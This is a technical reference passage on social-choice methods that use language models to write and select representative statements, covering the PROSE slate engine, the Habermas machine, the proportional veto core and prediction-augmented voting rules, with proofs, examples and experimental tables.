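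*Oral presentation at ICML '25*, the Hasso Plattner Institute's account of the work, promises a proportional summary "even if the language model makes small mistakes", but the guarantee requires every mistake to be small. It depends on β, the largest error in any prediction, so a single three-point miss makes it meaningless. With 100 people and 1,000 candidate statements, all 100,000 predictions must be off by less than three points. GPT-4o missed by 0.93 points on average on a scale of the same length in the abortion survey, so a three-point miss somewhere is very likely.

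### How much a better procedure could gain

No procedure can tolerate rating errors any better in the worst case. Boehmer and colleagues prove that, for any β and δ, no procedure can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ, however many queries it makes.

For example, suppose β = δ = 1 and a group would rate its ideal statement at 4. The model may write a version that the group rates at 3, then predict a rating of 2. It may also predict 2 for a statement aimed at other people, which the group rates at 1. If it predicts 2 for every person and every statement, the procedure cannot tell which statements the group likes. Whatever slate the procedure picks, there can be a group that rates every statement on it at 1, leaving a gap of 3 = 2β + δ between those ratings and the group's ideal.

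There is some room for improvement on missing supporters, at least when all statements cost the same. In the example with 100 people and γ = 0.5, suppose 38 people agree on an excellent statement. The model may keep returning statements with only 19 supporters, which the procedure rejects because a statement needs 20. The 38 people may then end up with something much worse.

A refined version of the procedure requires only *n*γ/(*B*γ + 1) supporters per statement, which here is 14.3, rounded up to 15. Five statements then account for 75 people, and the procedure assigns the other 25 wherever there is room. This protects any group of 29. While the whole group is unassigned, the model must find a statement with at least 15 supporters, which meets the requirement. The whole group can't remain unassigned until the end, because only 25 people are left over.

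In general, the refined version protects groups that exceed the usual size by any factor greater than *B*/(*B*γ + 1), compared with 1/γ for the standard version. In the example, this factor is 1.43 instead of 2. (The published proposition subtracts a tiny ε from the factor, but the impossibility result below shows that ε has to be added.) The gain shrinks as the slate grows, and with 20 statements the factor is 1.82. Unlike the standard version, the refined version requires γ and μ to be known in advance.

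In this example, no procedure can guarantee protection to groups as small as 28. Suppose every set of up to 28 people has a statement they all rate at 7 and everybody else rates at 1. The model could return only statements with at most 14 supporters, so five statements satisfy at most 70 people. That leaves at least 30 people, and any 28 of them share a statement they would all have rated at 7.

When statements vary in length, the procedure of Boehmer and colleagues achieves a factor of 1/(γμ). For a slate of |*W*| statements, they rule out any guarantee with a factor of (1/μ)·|*W*|/(|*W*|γ + 1) or less. The gap between the two values closes as the number of statements increases. With γ = 0.5, μ = 1 and 15 statements, they are 2 and 1.76.

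### Why extra candidates don't weaken the guarantee

The theorem still holds if someone adds further candidate statements in step 2, provided they fit within the length limit. The proof only requires the procedure to accept some statement at the right moment. If the generative query has supplied a statement with enough supporters, then the candidate with the most supporters has at least as many, which is also enough for its length. Whoever wrote that candidate, the procedure assigns to it only people whose predicted rating of it is at or above the acceptance level, as the proof requires.

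This makes the generative query much easier to implement. The parameters γ, δ and μ have to hold only for the best candidate in each round, so one good statement among fifty bad ones is enough. The candidates can come from several models and prompts, from earlier rounds or from the participants. A different candidate may still win and make some people worse off, but only within the limits the theorem already allows.

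However, this relies on accurate ratings. Each new candidate adds one prediction per person, and β has to cover all of them. The procedure also picks the candidate with the most predicted supporters, which favors statements that the model overrates. If fifty bad candidates include a bland one that the model wrongly predicts everybody will love, the procedure puts it on the slate. Extra candidates thus make up for a poor writer but make the result depend more on accurate predictions.

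### Simulated errors

The theorem describes the worst case, so Boehmer and colleagues also simulated what typically happens. Each simulated population has 60 people, with random opinions from 1 to 5 on each of five issues, and a budget of 15. A statement takes a position on one or more issues and uses 1 unit of the budget per issue, so four people's share of the budget covers a statement about one issue and 20 people's share covers a statement about all five. A person scores a statement by adding up, for each issue it mentions, 2.5 minus the distance between its position and their own. There are only 7,775 possible statements, so a computer can find the correct answer to every query and then add errors of a chosen size. The table shows averages over 100 simulated populations, with random errors up to the given limits.

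| β and δ | γ and μ | Average score, fast | Average score, expensive | Slates violating exact cBJR, fast | Slates violating exact cBJR, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.86 | 4.26 | 65 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 3.15 | 3.44 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2.62 | 2.95 | 100 | 100 |

Exact cBJR often failed even when errors were small, as the theorem permits. But the violations were much milder than the theorem allows, even for the fast version, which has no guarantee when ratings are wrong. A third version, which could add only statements that covered all five issues, violated exact cBJR in 31 of 100 populations even with perfect answers.

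The version with more queries outperformed the fast one when the errors were as harmful as the limits allowed. In this test, every predicted rating was off by the full β, and the generative query returned the worst statement that still counted as accurate. At the largest error size, the average score was 2.46 for the version with more queries and 0.88 for the fast one. The additional queries therefore help modestly when errors are random and much more when they are close to the worst case.

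### PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues implemented the procedure as PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which uses GPT-4o for both queries. It needs only a length limit and some text by each person, such as a product review. Fish and colleagues' earlier implementation required a detailed survey in which participants also rated example statements.

To predict a rating, PROSE asks GPT-4o for two scores from 1 to 6. One measures how much the person would agree with the statement, and the other measures how many of the person's specific points it contains. PROSE subtracts up to one point from the agreement score for missing detail. For instance, a statement that scores 5 for agreement and 2 for detail gets 4.2. Boehmer and colleagues added this correction because language models tended to overrate short, generic statements, and extra candidates make this kind of error worse.

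PROSE uses many extra candidates for the generative query. Like Fish and colleagues' implementation, it finds groups of people who agree with one another without relying on GPT-4o. Its four methods mostly compare numerical representations of people's texts. It runs each method twice and has GPT-4o write a statement for each group. It then chooses among these eight statements and all earlier ones that fit the length limit. Even so, the quality of the statements starts to fall when a query covers many people with diverse opinions.

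PROSE wouldn't quite meet the conditions of the main theorem even if GPT-4o made no errors. The theorem requires the procedure to try every length limit, but PROSE tries only 12 or 17 to save money. Boehmer and colleagues justify this by the fast version's good results in the simulations.

The experiments with PROSE use four datasets. Two contain reviews of a birth control pill, one with all ratings equally common and one with only very low, middling and very high ratings. The third contains reviews of a weight-loss drug. Each of these three covers 80 people and has a budget of 160 words. The fourth has a budget of 164 words and covers 41 people who suggested improvements to Bowling Green, Kentucky, on Polis, a platform where participants post comments and vote on each other's.

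PROSE competed with four simpler methods:

- **Unit cost:** PROSE with five statements of any length, in the spirit of Fish and colleagues' original procedure.
- **Clustering:** an algorithm sorts people into groups, and GPT-4o writes one statement per group, with a length in proportion to the group's size.
- **Zero-shot:** GPT-4o reads all the texts and writes the whole slate in response to a single prompt.
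- **Contextless zero-shot:** GPT-4o writes the slate from the topic alone, without any of the texts.

The table shows the mean rating, from 1 to 6, that people would give their assigned statement, followed by the rate of violations. To measure this rate, Boehmer and colleagues sampled 100 of the statements PROSE generated while running and counted how many would give some group a justified complaint.

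| Method | Birth control, even | Birth control, uneven | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| Unit cost | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| Zero-shot | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
| Contextless zero-shot | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

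PROSE has the highest mean rating and the fewest violations on every dataset. Its lead in mean rating ranges from 6 to 40 percent and is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The two exceptions are the unit-cost and contextless methods on the weight-loss reviews. Less satisfied people also fare better under PROSE. On each dataset, three-quarters of people rate their statement at about 3 or higher, while the corresponding threshold for the other methods is between 2 and 2.8. A rating of 3 means the statement captures most of what the person wrote, with some omissions or contradictions.

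Asking a model for a representative summary in one prompt, the obvious alternative to these procedures, does badly on the drug reviews. On the weight-loss reviews, GPT-4o scored higher when it had not read any of them. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, cite other research in which model-written summaries of deliberations under-represented minority voices.

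The comparison with the unit-cost method supports using a word budget. The unit-cost slates were two to three times as long as the others and still got lower ratings, partly because five statements could not cover the full range of opinions. By contrast, PROSE wrote 19 short statements for Bowling Green.

These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. The ratings come from a second, more elaborate GPT-4o prompt, not from the people themselves. The violation rate covers only statements PROSE had already generated, so an excellent statement that GPT-4o never generated could not count against any slate. Even by this measure, exact cBJR fails on all four datasets. The tests show that PROSE improves on simpler methods but don't establish any value of β or γ for which the theorem would apply. This kind of slate has also been used little in practice. Grossi (2026) writes in *Computational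 Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that the study of representative sets of ideas has been almost exclusively academic.

### Repetition and cost

Six of PROSE's 19 statements about Bowling Green concern traffic, and several of them say nearly the same thing. Boehmer and colleagues trace this repetition to the falling acceptance level. While the level is high, a detailed statement about traffic narrowly falls short of the support it needs. A short statement that a few of its supporters like even more then gets onto the slate, and those people leave the pool. By the time the level is low enough for the detailed statement to qualify, too few of its supporters remain, and another short statement is chosen instead.

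The axiom permits this, since it only requires that people get a statement they like. Hafid and colleagues propose a stricter version for choosing among existing opinions. It rules out a slate if one of its opinions could be swapped for one less similar to the rest without violating BJR. In their tests on data from Remesh, another deliberation platform, the resulting rule gave the best compromise between representation and diversity for slates of up to about five opinions. They don't prove that a slate satisfying the stricter version always exists.

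PROSE also takes a lot of computation and time. Each slate needed between 9.6 and 25.4 million input tokens and 31 to 65 minutes. That is acceptable for a city consultation, but Kraiczy and colleagues rule it out for a chatbot that must represent a population while its user waits. Their own method predicts roughly what each simulated person would say, then runs only a handful of the simulations.

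It comes with a similar guarantee for bounded errors, in which a person's rating of a response is the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers representing the person and the response. Let α be the largest angle between a simulated person's response and the real person's opinion, which Kraiczy and colleagues' experiments could not measure. Let η be the largest error in predicting the simulated responses, which they can measure by running all the simulations. If all members of a large enough group are within an angle φ of some response, at least one of them gets a response within φ + 2α + 4η. With φ = 20°, α = 10° and η = 5°, that angle is 60°. So even if every member of the group would rate some response at 0.94 or higher, the guarantee is only that at least one of them gets a response they rate at 0.5 or higher.

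## Choosing one common-ground statement from a model's output

Some decisions, such as the joint position of a citizens' assembly, need a single statement rather than a slate that can give every large group its own. The most a minority can then expect is to block the statements it finds worst. An axiom called the proportional veto core formalizes this as a guarantee. Procedures that aim to satisfy it use a language model to write the statements and often to predict which ones people would reject, so the guarantee has to hold despite errors in both tasks.

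### The Habermas machine

The best-known system for writing common-ground statements is the Habermas machine, built mainly at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. A session has five steps:

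1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates, and a voting rule picks a winner from these predicted rankings.
4. The machine repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four winners. The participants rank these four themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
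5. The participants write critiques of that statement. The machine uses them to write revised statements, and the participants vote again.

Both votes use the Schulze rule. If one statement beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, that statement wins. Otherwise the majorities form a cycle, and the rule compares chains of majority wins by the narrowest win in each chain.

The model that predicts rankings has 1.4 billion parameters, according to the forum summary *Habermas Machine*, but it predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) attributes this to the smaller model's training on real rankings by participants. The simulated election in step 3 raised people's endorsement of the statements more than any other part of the system did.

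Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, who received some training and a bonus for winning statements. To check how the machine treated minorities, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into numbers and measured where it lay between agreement and disagreement. Minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had an average weight of 0.29 in the first group statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

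### Majorities and common ground

Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze rule is majoritarian, since it can override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority. Whether this is a fault depends on the decision. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example in which sixty people rank three options in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and forty rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The Schulze rule picks *a*. If the options are candidates for president, this is reasonable, because 60 percent of the public would constantly challenge *b*. If they are meeting times, *b* is better, because almost everybody could attend. Choosing a common-ground statement is more like choosing a meeting time, because the statement should be acceptable to almost everybody.

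Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule partly because it satisfies independence of clones, which means that near-identical statements don't split the vote. Chooi and colleagues argue that this property can lead to a bad choice when a model writes the options. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, the rule treats them as a single option, and the insulting statement wins if even a slight majority prefers it.

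*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* raises a separate objection, that the Habermas machine pursues fairness only in the vote, after the model has written the candidate statements. The paper instead treats writing as a series of next-token choices and looks for the series that is best for the least satisfied participant.

### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto core in 1981. It lets a coalition of voters block an option if they all prefer a large enough set of other options. The larger the coalition, the smaller that set can be. For example, a coalition of 30 percent of the voters can block an option only if all its members prefer more than 70 percent of the options to it.

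A language model can write endlessly many statements, so counting options no longer works. Chooi and colleagues use probabilities instead. Let *D* be the distribution of the model's outputs for a fixed prompt, and let μ(*S*) be the probability that a random output belongs to the set *S*. A coalition *T*, out of *n* people, ε-blocks a statement *a* if there is a set *S* such that:

- every member of *T* prefers every statement in *S* to *a*, and
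- μ(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε.

The ε-proportional veto core (the ε-core for short) consists of all statements that no coalition ε-blocks.

Suppose ten residents need one statement about the rail yard, and the model's outputs come down to three.

| Statement | Share of outputs | Residents 1–6 | Residents 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site should become a park | 35% | 1st choice | 3rd choice |
| Half should become a park and half homes | 35% | 2nd choice | 2nd choice |
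| The site should become homes | 30% | 3rd choice | 1st choice |

The park statement wins any majority vote, but with ε = 0, residents 7–10 can block it. As 40 percent of the group, they need to prefer more than 60 percent of the outputs to it, and they prefer the other two statements, which make up 65 percent. Residents 1–6 can block the homes statement because they need to prefer more than 40 percent of the outputs to it and they prefer 70 percent. No group can block the compromise. Residents 1–6 prefer only the park statement to it, which is 35 percent of outputs, and residents 7–10 prefer only the homes statement, which is 30 percent. The compromise is therefore the only statement in the core.

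A larger ε makes blocking harder. At ε = 0.05, residents 7–10 would need to prefer more than 65 percent of the outputs to the park statement, so they can no longer block it. Chooi and colleagues define a statement's critical ε as the smallest ε at which it enters the core, and use it to measure how far the statement is from common ground. The critical ε is 0 for the compromise, 0.05 for the park and 0.3 for homes.

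Some allowance is necessary because the 0-core can be empty when there are infinitely many statements. For instance, if for every statement there is another that everybody prefers, the whole population blocks every statement. But the allowance leaves small groups unprotected. A coalition whose share of the population is ε or less would need to prefer more than 100 percent of the outputs, so it can never block a statement. At ε = 0.1, for example, the guarantee does not protect a group that makes up 10 percent of the population.

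The core can also contain many statements. Ianovski and Kondratev show that when many voters rank a few options at random, the core contains half of the options on average. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the statement in the core with the highest Borda score, which is the total points a statement gets for its position on each ballot.

### Striking out statements one at a time

To find a statement in the ε-core, Chooi and colleagues adapt a veto procedure of Moulin's:

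1. Draw τ statements from the model.
2. Draw a random person from the population and strike out that person's least favorite among the remaining statements.
3. Repeat step 2, with a new random draw each time, until one statement is left.

The proof compares the sample with the whole population. Suppose the surviving statement *a* is outside the ε-core. Then some coalition *T* and some set *S* block it, and their shares, |*T*|/*n* and μ(*S*), add up to more than 1 + ε. In a large enough sample, *T*'s share of the people drawn and *S*'s share of the statements drawn are each very likely to be at most ε/4 below their true values. If both are, they add up to more than 1 + ε/2.

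Counting the strikes shows that this is impossible. Whenever the procedure drew a member of *T*, *a* was still on the list, and that person struck their least favorite remaining statement, which they liked less than *a*. The struck statement therefore can't belong to *S*. Each draw from *T* removes a different statement outside *S*, so the two shares add up to at most 1.

For each sampled statement outside the core, the proof needs only one coalition and one set that block it, so the sample doesn't have to represent every possible coalition accurately. The required sample size therefore depends on ε and the failure probability δ, but not on the size of the population.

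### Producing a good statement and identifying one

A few draws from the model are enough to find a statement in the ε-core with high probability. Chooi and colleagues prove that the ε-core contains at least a share ε of the model's outputs. In their proof, each of the *n* people in turn removes their least favorite remaining outputs, up to a share (1 − ε)/*n* of the total. At least a share ε remains, and a similar counting argument proves that no coalition can block any of these outputs. A random draw therefore misses the core with probability at most 1 − ε, and *m* independent draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*. For ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, 30 draws are enough.

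Identifying that statement takes far more draws. The theorem sets

τ = (8/ε²) · log((32/(ε²δ)) · log(32/(ε²δ))),

which is about 10,800 for the same ε and δ. The table shows both numbers for δ = 0.05.

| ε | Draws that contain a good statement | Draws in the theorem for identifying one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10,800 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 47,900 |

The number of draws needed to produce a good statement grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the number needed to identify one grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε². No procedure can avoid this growth. Suppose the model writes only two statements, A and B, and half the population prefers each. At ε = 0.1, the people who prefer A can block B if slightly more than 60 percent of the outputs are A, and the people who prefer B can block A if slightly more than 60 percent are B. A procedure has to determine which case holds. This is like determining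 which way a biased coin leans, which takes four times as many tosses when the bias is half as large. The same argument applies to the number of questions about people's preferences, if A and B are equally common and either 60 or 40 percent of people prefer A.

The sample sizes in these results grow at the same rate, but the actual numbers are far apart. About 65 draws are enough to distinguish the two cases with 95 percent confidence, so the example doesn't show that 10,800 are necessary. The theorem's figure always suffices, but much smaller samples may work well.

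The calculation for producing a good statement also gives a rough check on the Habermas machine. With 95 percent probability, 16 independent draws contain a statement in the 0.17-core, which gives some protection to groups of more than 17 percent. In a group of five, that includes a single dissenter, who makes up 20 percent. Participants choose among only four statements, however. If these count as draws from the distribution of simulated winners, the same calculation guarantees only a statement in the 0.53-core, which protects groups of more than 53 percent and therefore no minority. The four may well include a better statement, but their number alone doesn't guarantee it.

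The strike-out procedure is too demanding for people to carry out at the theorem's sample size, because the first person drawn would have to find their least favorite among 10,800 statements. Chooi and colleagues show that this can be done by comparing two statements at a time, keeping the less popular one for comparison with the next until the list ends. The whole run takes about 58 million comparisons, and they prove that no method can find a core statement for the same sample with fewer in the worst case. In practice, a model therefore has to predict most of the answers.

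### When some of the strikes are wrong

Chooi and colleagues' theorem assumes that every strike is correct. The following extension is original to this reference and based on their proof. If at most a fraction *q* of the τ − 1 strikes are arbitrary, meaning that each may remove any statement still on the list, then the surviving statement lies in the (ε + *q*)-core with probability at least 1 − δ.

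1. Suppose the surviving statement *a* is outside the (ε + *q*)-core. Then some coalition *T* and some set *S* block it, and their shares of the population and of the model's outputs add up to more than 1 + ε + *q*.
2. Strikes have no influence on which statements and people the procedure draws. The sampling argument therefore still holds, and with probability at least 1 − δ the shares of *T* and *S* in the sample add up to more than 1 + ε/2 + *q*.
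3. Let *t* be the number of draws that select a member of *T*. At most *q*(τ − 1) of the resulting strikes are wrong, so at least *t* − *q*(τ − 1) are correct. Each correct strike removes a statement that the person likes no better than *a*, which can't belong to *S*.
4. Since *a* is not in *S* either, at most τ − 1 − *t* + *q*(τ − 1) of the sampled statements belong to *S*.
5. Dividing by τ shows that the share of *S* in the sample is at most 1 − *t*/(τ − 1) + *q*. The share of *T* is *t*/(τ − 1), so the two add up to at most 1 + *q*. This contradicts step 2.

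This procedure cannot avoid the loss of *q*. Suppose everybody ranks the statements in the same order, and a tenth of the strikes wrongly remove the best statements. Everybody then prefers about a tenth of the model's outputs to the surviving statement, so its critical ε is about 0.1.

Isolated mistakes weaken this guarantee much less than the one for slates, which a single large prediction error can make empty. One wrong strike out of 10,775 adds less than 0.0001 to ε, however wrong it is. Many errors add nothing, because step 3 only requires that the person likes the struck statement no better than the survivor. A model that removes someone's second-worst statement instead of the worst therefore usually does no harm.

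With ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.05, a coalition of 30 percent must prefer more than 85 percent of the outputs to block a statement, compared with 80 percent when all strikes are correct. Groups of up to 15 percent lose their protection entirely. Because *q* is an average over the whole population, it can be only about 0.05 even if the model misreads every member of a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English.

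Long lists can also increase *q*. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, play voters with different backgrounds and rank 100 statements. When the model scored each statement at low reasoning effort, its rankings almost exactly reversed the order of the statements in the prompt, whoever the voter was (a correlation of −0.99). Asking repeatedly for the ten best and ten worst of the remaining statements brought the correlation to 0.04.

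### The output distribution sets each group's power

Even if every strike is correct, the guarantee is only as fair as the distribution *D*. Suppose the ten residents keep the same preferences, but the model now writes the park statement 50 percent of the time, the compromise 30 percent and the homes statement 20 percent. Residents 7–10 prefer only 50 percent of the outputs to the park statement, so they can no longer block it. Residents 1–6 can block the compromise because they prefer the park statement, which makes up 50 percent of the outputs, more than the 40 percent they need. The core now contains only the park statement.

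The strike-out procedure's guarantee still holds, but because the model writes about parks so often, residents 1–6 have more power to block statements and residents 7–10 have less. Exact copies of a statement would not affect the result under the Schulze rule, but in the veto core each copy adds weight. This weighting lets a small minority block an insulting statement that the model rarely generates, but it also means a repetitive or slanted model can shift the outcome.

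Chooi and colleagues discuss several ways to choose a *D* that people would accept. One is to use a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to be an assistant, because base models seem more politically moderate. Another is to fine-tune a model for this. A third is to pick a random participant and have the model write from that person's perspective. This gives each participant equal influence on *D* if the model portrays them correctly.

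They also consider weighting statements by how much people value them in total. A statement is then the only one in the core if slightly more than half the population ranks it first and it has more than half of the total value. A majority with a strong preference can therefore still prevail. The choice of weights also matters in elections with a fixed list of candidates, for which *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) compares weighting all candidates equally with weighting them by their scores on the ballots.

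The Habermas machine has no comparable safeguard. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the machine's developers only prevented the model from suggesting identical candidates. The essay recommends that the candidates reflect majority and minority opinions in proportion. A proportional set would also make a better *D*, but nobody can tell from the winning statement alone whether the set was proportional.

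### Experiments with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on simulated electorates of 100 people with different backgrounds. GPT-5 mini wrote one statement from the perspective of each person and then ranked all 100 statements as each person would. The distribution *D* gave these 100 statements equal weight. Each voting rule chose a winner using only 20 random voters and 20 random statements. Chooi and colleagues then computed that winner's critical ε for the full electorate.

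To represent the veto core, they used Ianovski and Kondratev's veto by consumption. Every option starts with the same capacity, and all voters "eat" their least favorite remaining option at the same speed. The last option left wins. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, the larger group eats *c* first while the smaller group eats two-thirds of *a*. The larger group moves on to *b*, but *a* runs out when *b* is half eaten, so *b* wins. Unlike the procedure with random strikes, this rule needs no lottery and treats all voters alike.

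The table shows the average critical ε for the three most polarizing of six topics. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place rankings, and plurality picks the one with the most.

| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
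| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0063 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |

With twenty voters and twenty statements, veto by consumption came very close to the core, although the theorem would require thousands. The rules' order of performance was the same on real rankings, which included data from the Habermas machine experiments.

The results only modestly support the objection to the Schulze rule. On abortion, its average critical ε is more than ten times that of veto by consumption but still only about 0.01, so its typical winner is close to common ground. The difference matters more in the worst runs on abortion, where the critical ε reached about 0.14 for Schulze and 0.016 for veto by consumption.

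A model can also write the common-ground statement directly, without a vote. Chooi and colleagues tried this with four levels of information. For a mixed electorate, the results were about as good as those of the better voting rules. They then repeated the test with all-conservative and all-progressive electorates, which they selected by keywords in the simulated people's descriptions. The table shows the average critical ε on abortion.

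| Method | Mixed | Conservative | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| Model given the topic and 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| Model given the topic, 20 statements and their rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Model given the topic and descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |

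For conservative voters, the model given only the topic had an average critical ε of 0.28. This could mean, for instance, that 80 percent of the voters all prefer the same 48 of the 100 statements to the model's. Giving the model descriptions of the voters helped most, but the result was still far worse than the veto rule's average of 0.001.

Chooi and colleagues expected a decline for one-sided electorates, because developers train models to suit the general population. The much smaller decline for progressives suggests that the consensus statements the model generated on abortion were already close to their views. This pattern does not hold for every topic. On healthcare, the model given only the topic did slightly better for conservatives (0.005) than for a mixed electorate (0.008), and on the Electoral College it did about equally badly for conservatives and progressives.

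Giving a model more information doesn't always help either. When the model chose one of 20 existing statements for a mixed electorate, adding the voters' rankings raised its average critical ε from 0.004 to 0.014 on abortion and from 0.005 to 0.037 on the Electoral College. Veto by consumption used the same rankings and stayed below 0.001 on both topics. Letting a fixed rule combine the preferences is therefore safer than giving them to the model.

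The tests with one-sided electorates favor the veto rule in two ways. Critical ε measures what the rule is designed to achieve. The rule also chose from statements written from the voters' perspectives, whereas the model given only the topic had to guess who the voters were. If the 20 statements had come from a single generic prompt, the veto rule might have had nothing better to choose from than what that model wrote. Because the voters were simulated, a low critical ε shows that a statement suits GPT-5 mini's idea of a conservative, which may not match real conservatives.

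## Combining real ballots with a model's prediction

In the procedures for slates and common-ground statements, a model's answers often substitute for ballots that people never cast. If everyone ranks the options themselves, the model can instead just suggest which option is best. A voting rule can then use the suggestion to improve the outcome when it is good, while limiting the harm when it is bad.

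### Metric distortion

Researchers measure the improvement and the harm by metric distortion. They treat voters and candidates (which can be statements) as points in a space. The distance between a voter and a candidate represents how bad it would be for that voter if the candidate won. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest, and the rule receives these rankings but not the distances. A candidate's social cost is the sum of its distances from all voters. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the social cost of its winner and the lowest social cost of any candidate, over all distances that fit the rankings.

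Suppose ten residents are evenly split between a park statement and a homes statement that are 2 units apart, and the rule picks the park. The five who prefer homes may be at the homes statement, while the five who prefer the park may be halfway between the two, at distance 1 from each. The residents' total distance to the park statement is then 5 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 15, and their total distance to the homes statement is 5, a ratio of 3. If the rule had picked homes, the mirrored positions would give the same ratio. Every deterministic rule, meaning one that doesn't use a lottery, therefore has a distortion of at least 3.

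According to *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026), the best known guarantee fell from 5 to 4.236 and then to 3. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) first reached 3 in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*. Any further improvement requires a lottery or more information than the rankings contain.

### Giving the predicted winner a head start

Berger, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-Augmented Metric Distortion via (p,q)-Veto Core*, use a prediction of the best candidate as the extra information. Their rule is a variant of veto by consumption in which the candidates start with different capacities. The designer first chooses a number δ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Here δ stands for the confidence placed in the prediction and has nothing to do with the rating shortfall of generated statements. With *n* voters, the rule works as follows:

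1. Each candidate starts with one point per first-place vote. The predicted candidate gets 2δ*n*/(1 − δ) extra points.
2. All voters continuously remove points from their least favorite candidate that still has any. They all work at the same speed, which the rule sets so that the last points disappear after exactly one unit of time.
3. The candidate whose points last until the end wins. If several last that long, the predicted candidate wins if it is among them, and otherwise the rule may pick any of them.

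Of the ten residents who had to agree on one statement about the rail yard, residents 1–6 rank the park first, the compromise second and homes third, and residents 7–10 rank them in the opposite order. If a model predicts that the compromise is best, and δ = ⅓, the compromise gets ten extra points, as many as there are voters.

| Time | Park | Compromise | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
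| 1/3 | 3.3 | 10 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Residents 1–6 first use up the points for homes and then start on the compromise. Residents 7–10 use up the points for the park. The compromise keeps its points longest and wins. Without the prediction, the compromise would have started with no points, because nobody ranks it first, and the park would have won.

Voters can still overrule the model. With only two candidates, the predicted one wins if at least a share (1 − δ)/2 of voters prefer it. At δ = ⅓, it needs a third of the votes instead of half.

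### The price of trusting the prediction

Berger and colleagues prove that the rule has a distortion of at most (3 − δ)/(1 + δ) when the prediction is correct (its consistency) and at most (3 + δ)/(1 − δ) for any prediction (its robustness).

| δ | Extra points per 100 voters | Votes needed against one rival | Distortion if the prediction is right | Distortion for any prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
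| 0 | 0 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 45% | 2.64 | 3.44 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 33% | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 25% | 1.67 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 10% | 1.22 | 19 |

No deterministic rule can achieve a better combination, and an example with two candidates is enough to prove it. Suppose candidates P and Q are again 2 units apart, and just over a third of the voters prefer P, the predicted candidate, while the rest prefer Q.

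If the rule picks Q, the prediction that P is best may still have been correct. P's supporters may be exactly at P, and Q's supporters halfway between the two. If P and Q are 2 units apart, the total distance for every three voters is about 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 to Q and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 to P. Because P has slightly more than a third of the votes, the ratio is slightly above 2. A rule that guarantees a ratio of at most 2 when the prediction is correct must therefore pick P.

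But the same rankings also fit distances in which P's supporters are halfway between P and Q, and Q's supporters are at Q. For every three voters, the total distance is then about 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 to P and 1 to Q. As the number of voters grows, the ratio of these totals can get arbitrarily close to 5. With a share of (1 − δ)/2 instead of a third, the same argument gives the general formulas.

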